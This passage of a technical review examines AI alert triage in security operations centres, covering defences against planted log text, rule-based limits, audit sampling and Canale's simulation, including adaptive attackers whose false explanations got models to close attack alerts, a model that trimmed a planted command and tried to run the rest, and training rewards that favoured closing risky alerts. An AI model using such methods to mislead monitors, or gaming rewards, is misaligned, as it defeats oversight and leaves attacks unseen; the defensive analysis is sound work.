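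A SOC could reduce this risk by letting answers based on outside text raise suspicion but never lower it. The reader's "yes" could then escalate an alert, but its "no" could not close one without evidence from fields the attacker didn't write. An attacker could no longer hide an attack by persuading the reader that it was harmless, but could still cause false alarms and add to a flood. The rule would also have kept the alert about the image open, since it was cleared based only on the request itself.

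Ordinary code can check some outputs better than a model can. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of nine defensive set-ups in which an adaptive attacker made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from a model. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held used the application's code to check each response before the user received it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

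That success doesn't transfer directly to triage verdicts, because code that can search a response for a known secret can't check whether a verdict of "benign" is true. Code can still add facts that a summary must not omit. In the login example, the software could count the attempts itself and print "five failures, one success" above the model's summary. The analyst would then see the successful login even if an attacker got the model to leave it out.

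### Rules that the model can't change

The last layer limits the damage when the model is wrong. A deterministic policy does this with fixed rules outside the model. The software that applies the rules is what older computer-security work calls a reference monitor. According to Narisetty and colleagues, a reference monitor must check every action, be impossible for the attacker to alter, and be small enough for people to verify.

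The policy should follow the principle of least privilege, giving the agent only the access its task requires. An agent that can only read logs and write reports can't change the firewall, however convincing the planted text is. For agents that need more access, Shah suggests allowing reads automatically, requiring approval for changes and blocking the most dangerous commands. These restrictions work even if nobody detects the attack.

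A model's own caution is a poor substitute for fixed rules. In Shah's tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro once flagged a planted command as suspicious, deleted the obviously malicious part and tried to run the rest. The test software intercepted the edited command, which would otherwise have changed a system setting. A fixed rule against changing such settings would have blocked both the original and the edited command.

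Tsegai and colleagues restrict searches in a similar way. In their triage design, only one component contacts the SIEM, and it contains no language model. It runs searches that another component requests in a fixed format. Planted text can therefore influence which searches the model requests, but only within what the format allows. The models may still read hostile text in the records that come back.

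Narisetty and colleagues compared several systems that enforce rules outside the model. One of them, CaMeL, completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. None of the attacks it was designed to stop succeeded, but it used about 2.8 times as many tokens. At that rate, a ten-cent investigation would cost 28 cents, and a SOC with $500 a day could investigate about 1,800 alerts instead of 5,000.

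Most results for such systems come from fixed tests, as the early results for filters did. Narisetty and colleagues therefore ran a small adaptive test of Progent, which checks each of an agent's actions against a list of rules. Progent reduced the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written to get around it succeeded 2.6% of the time. They used one small model and one handmade attack, so they say the result is consistent with fixed rules being harder to defeat but doesn't prove it.

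Rules should hold up better than filters, because persuading the model doesn't change what the rules allow. Their weak point is the labels that mark data as trusted or untrusted. Narisetty and colleagues note that one system, FIDES, treats unlabelled data as trusted, so a single missing label can let hostile data through. An analyst can cause the same problem by pasting part of a log into a chat with the agent, because the system may treat the attacker's text as the analyst's own request.

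A policy also can't correct a bad decision that it permits. If the agent is allowed to close low-severity alerts, it may close one from a real attack. Rules can keep the agent away from administrator accounts, cap the number of machines it isolates in an hour, and keep an alert open when a log source was offline, but they can't determine whether the closures they allow are right.

### Why the agent shouldn't approve its own proposal

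In the AIOps study, an attack counted as successful when the agent settled on the harmful repair. The attacker has won at that point if the agent can carry out its own recommendations, but someone who must approve the repair first may still stop it.

Asking an agent "are you sure?" after it proposes a change adds little protection, because the text that led it to propose the change is still in its context. A second model or log source helps only if it fails independently of the first.

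In Tsegai and colleagues' design, the model that challenges each verdict receives the evidence but not the first model's reasoning, so it doesn't start from the same interpretation. This separation should catch careless conclusions, but it protects less against false evidence because both models read the same records. An approver would be more independent if it received only the proposed action and the fields that the attacker couldn't write.

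A human approver can make the same mistake as the agent. Pasquini and colleagues chose harmful repairs that would look reasonable to a person, but didn't test whether people would accept them. In Bono's phishing trial, though, analysts often accepted the AI's wrong "not malicious" verdicts. Approvers should therefore see the exact change, the system it affects and the original records before they read the agent's explanation.

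The system also needs a safe default when nobody approves. Shah and Kathrotia cite an AI system for managing cloud services in which every test run ended, after a limited number of attempts, in either a verified change or a recorded failure. The equivalent in triage would be to keep an alert open until its closure passes the required checks.

Closing an alert needs this separation as much as changing a firewall does, but a SOC can't approve every closure by hand. If an agent proposes to close 900 alerts a day and each review takes 13 minutes, reviewing one day's closures would take 195 hours. A policy could require approval only for closures that involve administrator accounts or critical servers. If those make up 3% of the total, reviewing them would take about six hours, which is one analyst's working day in the earlier example.

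### Auditing the alerts that the agent closed

For the other closures, the SOC can review a random sample afterwards. If each closure has a probability $f$ of review and $w$ of them are wrong, the chance that the sample includes at least one wrong closure is

$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - (1-f)^w.$$

An audit of a random 5% of closed alerts has a 14% chance of including at least one wrong closure if there are three, and a 79% chance if there are thirty. Audits are therefore much better at revealing a persistent weakness than at catching a single intrusion. If the agent wrongly closed three alerts a week, it would take about ten weeks of audits to reach a 79% chance of finding one.

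This assumes that the reviewer recognises every wrong closure. In Bono's trial, analysts caught 83% of the relevant malicious emails when they worked without AI and 54% when they saw the agent's wrong verdict. If reviewers did equally well with closed alerts, the chance of finding at least one wrong closure would be lower:

| Reviewers | Three wrong closures | Thirty wrong closures |
|---|---|---|
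| Recognise every error | 14% | 79% |
| Don't see the agent's verdict (83%) | 12% | 72% |
| See the agent's verdict (54%) | 8% | 56% |

The only drawback of hiding the verdict is that the check takes longer without the agent's report. Ordinary code should also choose the sample of closures that a person checks, because planted text may have misled the agent.

A sample with no errors is only weak reassurance. If 18 of a day's 900 closures (2%) were wrong, a 5% sample of 45 would miss all of them about 40% of the time. Even one error in the sample suggests about 20 overall, although an estimate based on one case is very rough. That is reason enough for the SOC to search for other closures that relied on the same kind of evidence and reopen them.

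Reviewing 45 closures a day would take almost ten hours. If the five analysts also handle 100 escalations, they have time for only 38 reviews, and approving closures would leave time for even fewer. The SOC would have to review a smaller sample, add staff or make the agent escalate less.

It can also direct more reviews to where mistakes are likely. Suppose the agent relied on attacker-written text in 90 of the 900 closures. The SOC could review 36 of those and nine of the other 810, for the same total of 45. If three wrong closures were among the 90, the chance of reviewing at least one would rise from 14% to about 78%. If they were among the other 810, that chance would fall to about 3%. The SOC should therefore move reviews away from the larger group only if it has good reason to trust those closures.

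## What happens when detection, AI triage and human review are tested together?

Evidence of an attack has to get from the first log record to a SOC analyst, but most studies test only one stage of that path. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, followed simulated attacks through detection, AI triage and the analysts' queue, and counted how many dropped out at each stage. No analysts took part. The study counts an attack as found once an alert about it stays open in the queue, so its results leave out any mistakes analysts would make afterwards.

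### A simulated company and its attacks

Canale wrote a program that generates the logs of an invented company with 200 employees, 343 managed devices, and 23 online services running on 166 machines. The design follows Google's public descriptions of its infrastructure. On an ordinary day, the company's 35 log sources record about 415,000 events. The program tracks which events belong to an attack.

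There are 26 types of attack. Some misuse an employee's account, for example by connecting from an unknown device. Others run malicious code on a server or misuse a service, which might suddenly read many times its usual amount of data. Canale divides the company's systems into five layers, and eight of the attack types leave evidence in two or more of them. A detector that checks one layer at a time would detect only part of such an attack.

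The program also generates harmless events that resemble attacks, such as engineers using emergency access during a real outage, nightly backups that copy large amounts of data, and newly installed software. Events like these account for much of a real alert queue. Canale tuned the detection rules using 16 of the attack types and wrote the other ten afterwards, to test how the system handles attacks that nobody had prepared for.

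### Recall within ten false positives a day

Recall is the share of attacks that at least one alert catches. On its own it favours noisy detectors, so Canale mainly reports recall within ten false positives a day. This measure counts only the attacks found by going through the alerts from highest score to lowest until false positives exceed ten a day.

The table shows averages over ten simulated periods of 36 hours, which Canale calls worlds:

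| Detection method | False positives a day | Attacks found, all alerts | Attacks found within ten false positives a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple signature rules | 4,640 | 73% | 0% |
| Rules tuned to the company | 62 | 60% | 52% |
| Tuned rules and other weak signals, combined | 11 | 63% | 63% |
| The same, with links between accounts and machines | 19 | 71% | 71% |

The signature rules found the most attacks but were useless within the budget. The measure somewhat overstates every method's performance because the cut-off is chosen using knowledge of which alerts are false. Canale therefore also set a cut-off on three worlds and applied it unchanged to the other seven. The best method still found 71% of attacks, but it averaged 10.9 false positives a day and exceeded ten a day in three of the seven worlds.

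The budget also leaves out the work that real attacks cause. An attack that touches several accounts and machines produces several alerts, and analysts have to open those too. If each day's alerts about one account or machine were grouped into a single case, and a team opened only the ten highest-ranked cases each day, it would find 46% of attacks with the best method and 25% with the tuned rules.

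### How weak signals add up

Many signs of an attack are too common to deserve an alert of their own. The combined methods keep a risk score $r$ between 0 and 1 for each account, device and service, and every new signal raises it:

$$r \leftarrow 1-(1-r)(1-w).$$

The arrow means that the result replaces the old score, and $w$ is the weight of the new signal. The formula would give the probability that at least one signal came from an attack if the weights were independent probabilities for each signal, but they aren't. Canale warns that the scores are useful for ranking alerts but can't be read as probabilities.

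The weight depends on how alarming the signal is and how often its rule fires. In the version Canale recommends,

$$w = \frac{s}{1+f/10},$$

where $s$ is the detector's score for the signal and $f$ is the number of times a day that the rule fires.

Suppose an employee's account connects from an unknown device. The detector scores this 0.9, and the rule fires five times a day, so the weight is 0.9/1.5 = 0.6. The account's risk rises from 0 to 0.6, which is below the 0.7 needed for an alert. The account then opens a dataset it has never used. This scores 0.6, and its rule fires twice a day, so the weight is 0.6/1.2 = 0.5. The new risk is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, and the system raises an alert.

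The alert also depends on timing, because the risk score halves every six hours. If the second signal came six hours after the first, the risk would have dropped to 0.3 and would rise only to 0.65, so there would be no alert. A longer half-life would catch this pair, but it would also let harmless signals accumulate. When Canale lengthened the half-life from one hour to 24, false positives rose from 9.7 to 120 a day.

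In the simulated company, the system without tuned rules found 49% of attacks within the budget when it used the discount above. It found 10% when it used a milder discount on common rules, which grew only with the logarithm of $f$.

Rarity is a much poorer guide in some other data. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) tested similar methods on eight sets of alerts, including one from a software company's production network where they staged an attack. They measured the probability that a random attack alert would rank above a random harmless one, so a score of 0.5 is equivalent to chance. Ranking by rarity alone averaged between 0.31 and 0.48, depending on the length of time considered.

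Ranking alerts by rarity did worst on attacks that repeatedly set off the same rules, such as scans, because it put those alerts at the bottom of the list. Counting the alerts about each machine worked perfectly on one of these datasets. Canale's attacks may leave fewer traces, which would explain why rarity helped there.

Uetz and colleagues got their best results by combining rarity with the rule's severity, the number of alerts, the variety of rules that fired, and irregular timing. This averaged 0.92, compared with 0.72 for severity alone, but it used alerts from both before and after the one being ranked. With only earlier alerts, the average fell to 0.75, hardly better than severity alone. A SOC that triages alerts as they arrive should expect something closer to 0.75.

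Even in Canale's simulation, rarity stopped helping when many new harmless programs appeared. At 300 a day, "never seen before" was no longer a rare signal, and recall on attacks that used new malicious programs fell from 70% to 5%. A separate classifier that examined the program files themselves found 95% of these attacks, with 1.6 false positives a day. The new harmless programs came from ordinary software turnover, and the study did not test deliberate decoy flooding.

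### Links between accounts and machines

The last method in the table above also builds a graph linking accounts, devices and services that appear in the same events. A signal about one of them adds 40% of the signal's weight to its neighbours, so a suspicious event on a laptop also raises the risk score of the laptop's owner. Risk doesn't spread through anything with more than 150 neighbours, since a service that everyone uses would otherwise spread it to the whole company.

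Canale tested the value of these links by removing them while keeping the same attacks, signals and budget. Recall fell from 81% to 62% on attacks that crossed layers, but only from 66% to 63% on attacks within a single layer.

This method requires records of who owns each device and which machine runs each service. The simulated company has complete records of both, but few real companies do. When Canale withheld the device inventory from a version without the graph, false positives rose by 64% because evidence about a person was no longer combined with evidence about their laptop. Removing the logs from production servers and their network did more damage, cutting the same method's recall from 72% to 28%.

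### How AI triage loses attacks

Canale then sent every alert from the combined method, without the graph, to a language model. The model received the alert, up to 25 of the events behind it, and context such as the employee's role and usual working hours. It had to label the alert "malicious", "benign" or "needs review" and give a confidence score. A "benign" label with a confidence of at least 0.7 closed the alert.

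The test used a two-day world with a reorganisation, a holiday and delayed logs, and scored the last day and a half. Detection found 39 of the 73 attacks in that time.

| Triage | False positives a day | Attack alerts closed | Detected attacks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.7 | 31 of 59 | 17 of 39 |
| Flash-Lite, with limits on what it may close | 7.3 | 17 of 59 | 11 of 39 |
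| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 21 of 59 | 12 of 39 |
| Gemini 4, with severe signals sent straight to analysts | 2.0 | 22 of 59 | 9 of 39 |
| Gemini 4, searching for evidence itself | 9.3 | 18 of 46 | 9 of 39 |

When the models judged every alert directly, they removed about 90% of the false positives but also dismissed 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks. The models had real evidence of these attacks but classified it as harmless. Neither model cited an event that wasn't in the record.

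The usual performance figures would not show this. After triage by Gemini 4, the queue contained about 43 alerts instead of 114, and 38 of the 43 concerned real attacks. An analyst working through that queue would have good reason to trust the tool and would see no sign of the 12 missing attacks.

Counting the attack alerts that the model closed is better but can still be misleading, because an attack with three alerts is lost only if the model closes all three. In the table, sending severe signals straight to analysts led Gemini 4 to close one more attack alert, but three fewer attacks were lost. A SOC that compared the two versions by closed alerts would therefore choose the one that lost more attacks.

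The same problem affects the results of Tsegai and colleagues, who counted alerts. Of the five common approaches they tested, the one that sent the fewest alerts to analysts (8.5%) dismissed 54.2% of the attack alerts. All the attack alerts came from one intrusion, so an analyst who received the rest of them might still have discovered it.

### Planted text that adapts

Canale also planted text in fields that the simulated attackers could write to. Fixed text that looked like an instruction had almost no effect. In the stronger of two tests, it caused Flash-Lite to close one attack and keep open three that it would otherwise have closed. It did not cause Gemini 4 to close any.

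False evidence was more effective when the attacker could revise it. Another language model wrote an innocent explanation for the activity, received only the target model's verdict, and tried again if the attack was still open. The table excludes attacks that the target model closed even without planted text (19 of 46 for Flash-Lite and 4 of 28 for Gemini 4).

| | Flash-Lite (27 attacks) | Gemini 4 (24 attacks) |
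|---|---|---|
| Closed after one attempt | 22% | 17% |
| Closed after up to four attempts | 37% | 17% |
| Closed after up to eight attempts | 56% | Not tested |
| Closed after up to four attempts, with limits on the model | 22% | 8% |

Flash-Lite closed 41% of the attacks with no planted text, so an attacker would often not need any against it. The first-attempt row is probably the most realistic, since an outsider usually can't see the verdict. Repeated attempts also draw attention, as more than 80% of them made the model call the activity malicious.

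### Limiting what the model may close

The design that Canale recommends uses the graph and gives the model much less authority. An alert goes through up to three checks:

1. A severe signal from a rule that rarely fires goes straight to analysts.
2. Any other alert with a risk score of at least 0.9 also goes to analysts, without a call to the model.
3. Gemini 4 judges the rest and can close an alert only by answering "benign" with a confidence of at least 0.9. Otherwise the alert stays open.

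Canale first ran this design on three two-day worlds, including the one used for the direct triage test, and then on three new ones generated after the design was final.

| | First three worlds | Three fresh worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 209 | 216 |
| Found by detection | 127 | 128 |
| Sent to analysts whatever the model said | 102 | 105 |
| Dependent on the model's verdict | 25 | 23 |
| Lost by the model | 0 | 4 |
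| Left open for analysts | 127 (61%) | 124 (57%) |
| False positives a day | 5.8 | 5.8 |

On the first three worlds, the model cut false positives from 17.8 to 5.8 a day and lost no attacks. The fresh worlds are a fairer test because they had no influence on the design. On those, the model lost 4 of the 23 attacks that depended on it. These counts are small, and even 0 out of 25 is compatible with a true loss rate of around 10%. In both sets, though, detection missed far more attacks than the model lost, including 82 of the first 209.

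Canale credits the policy for the low losses, but the study's comparisons suggest that the graph mattered more. On the first three worlds, Gemini 4 lost four of the 127 detected attacks when it judged every alert from the graph and the only limit on closing alerts was the original 0.7 confidence requirement. In the direct test without the graph, it had lost 12 of 39. The graph spreads the evidence of an attack over several accounts and machines, so the attack usually has several alerts. In the complete design, Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that contained attack events, but every one of those attacks still had another alert open.

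The limits on closing alerts kept the remaining four attacks from being missed, but added about 2.5 false positives a day. Applying the risk limit before the model's verdict instead of after it changed no outcomes, because the model couldn't close those alerts in either case. It did eliminate 19% of the model calls, and the riskiest alerts reached analysts without waiting for the model.

Having several alerts also helped against planted text. Canale aimed the adaptive attacker at seven of the attacks whose outcome depended on Gemini 4, and the attacker hid none of them. In two cases, it got Gemini 4 to close the targeted alert, but the attack had another alert that the attacker couldn't write to. An eighth attack had only one alert. Gemini 4 kept it open the first time but closed it on a rerun with no planted text, so the result of one run may not hold in the next.

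A fixed limit seems a better safeguard than asking the model to check its own work. Tsegai and colleagues tested two ways of having the model review its first decision. One corrected 16 errors but turned 79 correct decisions into errors, and the other corrected 25 but introduced 132.

### New attacks and larger companies

The 61% recall combines two very different results. On the 16 attack types that Canale could see while tuning the rules, the recommended design found 113 of 128 attacks (88%). On the ten types written later, it found 14 of 81 (17%). In the fresh worlds, recall before AI triage was similarly split, at 84% and 19%. A SOC that faces mostly unfamiliar attacks should therefore expect recall much closer to 17% than to 61%. The model can't recover the attacks that detection misses because it never receives alerts about them.

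Some of these gaps are easy to close once someone notices them. The system at first missed every bulk data theft that appeared in only one log. Canale then added a baseline for how much data each account or service normally reads from each table at each hour, and a similar one for data copied between sites. With these baselines, the system found 29 of 39 such thefts in the ten original worlds, with no extra false positives. But Canale wrote the baselines after seeing the misses, so this result doesn't show that the system would find an unfamiliar kind of attack.

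When Canale multiplied the number of people and the traffic by ten, recall at a limit of ten false positives a day fell from 62% to 32% in a version without the graph. Recall fell because ten times as much harmless activity produced more false alerts that ranked above real ones. Computing power was not the limit, since detection cost less than $0.0003 per million events at every size. A company ten times as large would normally have more analysts, and raising the false-positive limit in line with company size should soften the drop.

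### Training a smaller model for triage

Some SOCs can't send their logs to an outside company, so Canale also trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, to do the triage. The model first learned from alerts with known answers, through supervised training, and then from rewards for good verdicts, through reinforcement learning.

To test the model on new attacks, Canale left the ten later attack types out of the training data. After one pass of supervised training, the model wrongly closed 36% of the alerts about those types. Reinforcement learning raised the rate in all six runs, to between 43% and 86%. A second pass of supervised training reduced the rate to 13%.

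The reward may explain the increase. The model earned 1 point for closing a harmless alert and lost 1 for closing an attack. Sending an alert to review earned nothing if it was harmless and half a point if it was an attack. If $p$ is the probability of an attack, closing earns $(1-p)-p = 1-2p$ on average and review earns $0.5p$, so closing pays whenever

$$1-2p > 0.5p, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p < 0.4.$$

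The reward therefore favours closing an alert that has a 39% chance of being an attack. A SOC that considers a missed attack 100 times as bad as a needless review should close only alerts with less than about a 1% chance of being an attack.

Canale tested this explanation by making the penalty for closing an attack five times as large, which should have lowered the threshold to about 15%. In one run, wrong closures of the unfamiliar types fell from 57% to 43%, but in another they rose from 68% to 70%. The training method compares each answer with other answers to the same alert and rescales the differences, so a larger penalty often has no effect, and the cause remains uncertain.

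Reinforcement learning sometimes did harm, but when the training data included all the attack types, it reduced wrong closures from 27% to 16% of attack alerts, although Canale did this only once. In the recommended design on the first three worlds, the model trained this way lost 4 of the 25 attacks that depended on it, compared with 15 for the version with one pass of supervised training. The version with two supervised passes lost none, but it left 10.2 false positives a day.

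All the trained models output a confidence of 0.9 for every answer, because every example in their training data had that value. This exactly meets the policy's threshold for closing an alert, so the threshold never stopped them. Only the rules that kept severe and high-risk alerts away from the model still prevented it from closing alerts about real attacks.

### What the simulated analysts leave out

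Canale compared two ways of responding to alerts in one of the two-day worlds. When a simulated person reviewed every alert, the company contained 32 attacks, with a median containment time of 28.7 minutes, and needed 76 reviews a day. When the model's confident verdicts automatically triggered containment or closed alerts, the company contained only 17 attacks, but the median time fell to 8.9 minutes and reviews fell to six a day. Two of the 16 automatic actions each day hit harmless look-alikes.

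The simulated reviewers differed only in how long they took. Real analysts also make mistakes, probably more when attacks are rare. Attacks were very common in the simulation. The first three worlds contain 209 attacks in four and a half days, about 46 a day in a company of 200 people. Of the 482 alerts that Gemini 4 judged, 395 contained attack events. If such a company faced one attack a month, 5.8 false positives a day would add up to about 175 harmless alerts per attack.

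### Results on real logs

Canale also ran the detection methods, without AI triage, on data from outside the simulator. The hardest test used 58 days of login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, covering a period when testers attacked the network. With a limit of ten false positives a day, the methods produced only one alert that identified the testers' activity. It concerned one account and included evidence from 19 of the 169 recorded attacks. The alert came from a version that added a neural network trained on the links between users and machines.

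The Los Alamos data contains only one kind of log and no record of who owns which machine, so the system had almost nothing to combine. Many legitimate users also log in to a machine for the first time, which looks the same as an intruder's first login. On detailed activity records from a computer in a US defence research programme, the graph method found all three labelled attacks but raised 109 false positives a day. No method found any of the attacks when limited to ten false positives a day.

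Uetz and colleagues tested their combined ranking on a week of data from a production network. It placed nearly every attack alert above the harmless ones, while the detection rules' own severity levels ranked alerts no better than chance. The data contained about 15,000 alerts but only one staged attack, so the test can't show how the method would handle other attacks.

Nobody has published a test of Canale's complete design on real logs. One person built the simulator, wrote the attacks, tuned the rules and scored the results, so choices in one part could favour another without anyone noticing. Canale has published the code and result files, which would let another team write its own attacks or run the design on its own logs.

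## How should resistance to flooding and misleading logs be tested?

The most direct test is to give a triage system the same attacks twice, once with normal logs and once with interference. If the system misses more attacks with interference, the interference is the likely cause. A test that uses only the logs with interference can't separate misses caused by the interference from ordinary errors, because a weak model may close many attacks that contain no planted text, as Canale found.

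### Comparing the same cases

Suppose a SOC tests 100 attacks, and its system finds 80 of them normally and 72 under interference. If the two tests used separate sets of 100 attacks, a gap of at least eight would arise by chance about 19% of the time. If both tests use the same 100 attacks, the SOC can also see which results changed.

Suppose eight attacks went from found to missed and none went the other way. If the interference had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction, and all eight would go the same way only $2 \times (1/2)^8 = 0.8\%$ of the time. But if 20 attacks went from found to missed and 12 from missed to found, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 22% of the time. The net loss is eight in both cases, but only the first is strong evidence of harm. This calculation is McNemar's test, which Tsegai and colleagues used to compare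 their triage designs alert by alert.

In a simulator, it is easy to make pairs of cases that differ only in the added activity. When Canale adds extra activity to a simulated company, the original events stay exactly the same. People are harder to test with pairs because they remember cases, as the researchers in the university SOC did. It is better to show each analyst only one version of a case, chosen at random.

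The SOC should test flooding and misleading content separately so that it knows which one caused a failure. For flooding, it can keep the attack fixed and raise the number of false alerts in steps to find the volume at which reviewers stop reaching the real alert in time. A harmless surge of the same size, such as alerts from a large software update, would show whether decoys are worse than the same number of ordinary alerts. For misleading content, the SOC can compare the misleading text with neutral text of similar length in the same field, since the extra length alone might explain the result.

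### What to fix before the test

The SOC should choose its thresholds before it sees any results, because a tester who chooses them afterwards can pick whatever suits the test cases. These thresholds include the score that triggers an alert, the confidence at which the model may close one, and the number of false positives reviewers can handle. With flexible thresholds, Canale's methods for combining weak signals beat tuned rules by 11 to 19 percentage points. With thresholds fixed in advance, the gap grew to between 18 and 28 points. The rules gave many alerts the same score, and a fixed threshold could only keep or drop those alerts together.

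Testers also need to finalize prompts before the test, using separate alerts. Tsegai and colleagues set aside 170 alerts for development and finalized their system's instructions before running it on the alerts used for their reported results.

The test also needs harmless activity that looks like an attack, because a system that calls everything malicious would pass a test made up only of attacks. In the triage task in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged all ten attacks but also 134 of 166 harmless log segments. In Canale's direct triage test, deliberate look-alikes caused 2.7 of the 3.3 false positives a day that remained after Gemini 4 had judged the alerts. Without the look-alikes, the measured rate would have been less than one a day.

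Testers should withhold some attack types from the developers until the final test. Otherwise the test mostly measures how well the developers prepared for attacks they already knew. Canale found that the gap between familiar and unfamiliar attacks was about as large for the tuned rules as for the graph method.

A SOC that holds out only new attacks for testing can miss problems with unfamiliar harmless activity. Canale tested MalConv, a neural network that looks for malware in the raw bytes of a program. MalConv sent 0.09% of harmless programs for further inspection when they were built with familiar tools, but 29.9% when the tools were new to it, apparently because it had learned to recognise the tools.

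Simulated data can also accidentally reveal which events are attacks, for example if attack events have unusual ID numbers. Canale checked how well such clues separated attacks from normal events, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Identifiers did no better than chance (0.50). The format (0.61) and timing (0.63) of events gave away a little, but less than their actual content (0.72).

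Finally, each case should be run several times. A model that wrongly closes an alert in one run out of five will look safe 80% of the time if the case is run only once. Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, ran two models three times on each task with settings meant to make the output repeatable. The results still varied, and GPT-4o's varied more on harder tasks. Flash-Lite gave identical verdicts when Canale repeated a set of 169 alerts, but Gemini 4 didn't always do so.

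### Measuring missed attacks, delay, cost and workload together

A triage system can improve on one measure by getting worse on another. Three of the designs that Tsegai and colleagues tested show how much the choice of measure matters:

| Design | Attack alerts missed | Alerts sent to analysts | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quick investigation | 40.4% | about 11% | 5,075 |
| Majority vote of three investigations | 54.2% | 8.5% | 28,002 |
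| Separate agents that propose, challenge and judge | 3.1% | 18.4% | 33,942 |

The quick investigation is the cheapest, the vote gives analysts the least work, and the separate agents miss the fewest attacks. The separate agents cost about 11 cents and take 12.7 seconds per alert. At 1,000 alerts a day, the model would cost $109 and people would have 184 alerts to review, which would take about 40 hours at 13 minutes each. A test that reported only the computing bill would leave out the analysts' time, which is likely to be the larger expense.

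Delay matters most during a flood. When Canale replayed events faster than the detectors could process them, queueing the excess lost no attacks but left the system hours or even days behind. Dropping the excess kept the delay to about a minute but lost attacks. Measuring only missed attacks or only delay would hide one of these problems. A test can combine the two measures by counting an attack as found only if a reviewer opens one of its alerts within a fixed time, such as four hours.

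Combining all the results into a single score is riskier. Barnes gave each model a total reward on simulated incidents. DeepSeek 3.2 scored highest, at 3.45, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored lowest, at 2.37, although Sonnet took wrong containment actions in fewer incidents. The reward capped the penalty for wrong actions and included no penalty for failing to contain the attacker, so a model could score well by acting often. Barnes warns against using the total alone to decide whether to deploy a model.

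### What zero losses can show

A test that loses no attacks sounds conclusive, but the result depends heavily on the number of attacks. Suppose triage loses each attack with the same probability $p$, and the outcomes are independent. The probability of losing none of $n$ attacks is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest loss rate that is still compatible with zero losses at 95% confidence, we set this probability to 5%:

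$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

If a test of 25 attacks has no losses, the upper limit on the true loss rate is $p = 1 - 0.05^{1/25} \approx 11\%$. With seven attacks, the limit is about 35%. If the true rate were above the limit, a test with no losses would happen less than 5% of the time.

| Attacks tested, none lost | True loss rate could be up to |
|---|---|
| 7 | 35% |
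| 25 | 11% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The first two rows match Canale's results for the adaptive attacker and for Gemini 4 on the first three simulated worlds. On the fresh worlds, the model had 4 losses out of 23. The 95% confidence interval for that loss rate is about 5% to 39%, which overlaps with the interval of 0% to 11% from the first test. The model may therefore have been equally unreliable in both tests and luckier in the first.

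The independence assumption is often wrong, which usually makes the limits too optimistic. Suppose the 25 attacks belong to five types, and the model always makes the same decision about attacks of the same type. The test then contains only five independent results, and the upper limit rises from 11% to 45%. Running each of the 25 attacks ten times shows how consistent the model is on those attacks, but it doesn't produce 250 independent results.

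Very large tests can have the same problem. If the 15,000 failed attacks in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* were independent, the true leak rate would be at most 0.02%. But the attacker revised its earlier attempts over hundreds of rounds, so many of the attacks were probably variations on the same idea. The result is still impressive, but the 0.02% limit doesn't apply to kinds of attack the tester never thought of.

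Accuracy is also misleading when a test set is small and most of its alerts are harmless. Jajodia and colleagues used two sets of alerts, one of which had only five real attacks among its 35 alerts. Each of the four models caught four of the five attacks, which is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 28% to over 99%. GPT-5 had 97.1% accuracy on this set despite missing one of the five attacks. DeepSeek-Reasoner had 85.7%, the same accuracy a system would get by closing all 35 alerts as harmless.

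An overall miss rate can also hide a weakness against rare attacks. The separate agents in the table above missed 3.1% of all attack alerts, but four of the five that did not come from the two common kinds of website scanning. Five alerts are too few to estimate a rate, so a SOC worried about stolen administrator rights would need more test cases of that kind.

### Why the attacker has to adapt

A SOC can rerun a fixed set of hostile records whenever the model, the instructions or the log format changes, to check whether the update has made the system less resistant. It should use the real model, since Pandey and Bhujang's simulated analyst predicted real results poorly. But a developer can tune a system to pass a fixed set without making it much harder to fool.

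Nasr and colleagues argue that a convincing test needs the strongest possible attacker, who knows how the defence works and has no artificial limit on computing power. They also recommend including human attackers. Most SOCs couldn't test this thoroughly after every update, so they need to set a limit on the attacker's resources and publish it with the result.

The adaptive adversary in such a test revises its approach when the defence stops it. Its feedback budget is what it learns after each attempt and how many attempts it gets. Testing once with no feedback and once with every verdict visible would give the SOC a range of outcomes. Reporting the success rate after one, four and eight attempts is also more informative than a single final figure, as Canale's results for Flash-Lite showed.

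The adaptive test should use the same cases as the fixed one. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* ran its fixed test on 420 attacked cases but its adaptive test on only 40, which the researchers describe as a vulnerable subset. Attack success rates against several defences were low in the fixed test but reached as much as 50% in the adaptive one. Some of that increase may have come from choosing easier targets rather than from adapting the attacks.

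An adaptive attacker can also fail because it is a poor attacker. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a training method for resisting planted instructions, describes an attempt to use published attack software that learns from its successes. Against most combinations of model and defence, the software never received any reward, so it had nothing to learn from. The researchers did not count this as evidence of robustness, and limited their claims to fixed attacks. A simple check is to run the same adversary against a defence known to be weak. If it fails there too, its failure against a new defence is very little evidence that the new defence works.

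### What current benchmarks test

Public benchmarks mostly measure whether a model can investigate an attack when nobody is trying to mislead it. They also differ in how much of the investigation they leave to the model.

ALERT-BENCH, built by Tsegai and colleagues, is close to everyday triage because the model starts with one alert and has to search for the evidence itself. In AuditBench, published by Anand and colleagues in June 2026, the model receives the relevant logs and has to judge an alert or find a particular kind of intruder activity. In the AuditBench triage task, GPT-5 flagged all ten attacks and 15 of 166 harmless segments. The models were worst at finding an intruder's movement between machines, and the best of the five identified 7 of 19 such movements on the public dataset. Changing the instructions or log format helped some models and hurt others, so the researchers caution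 against using the scores to rank models.

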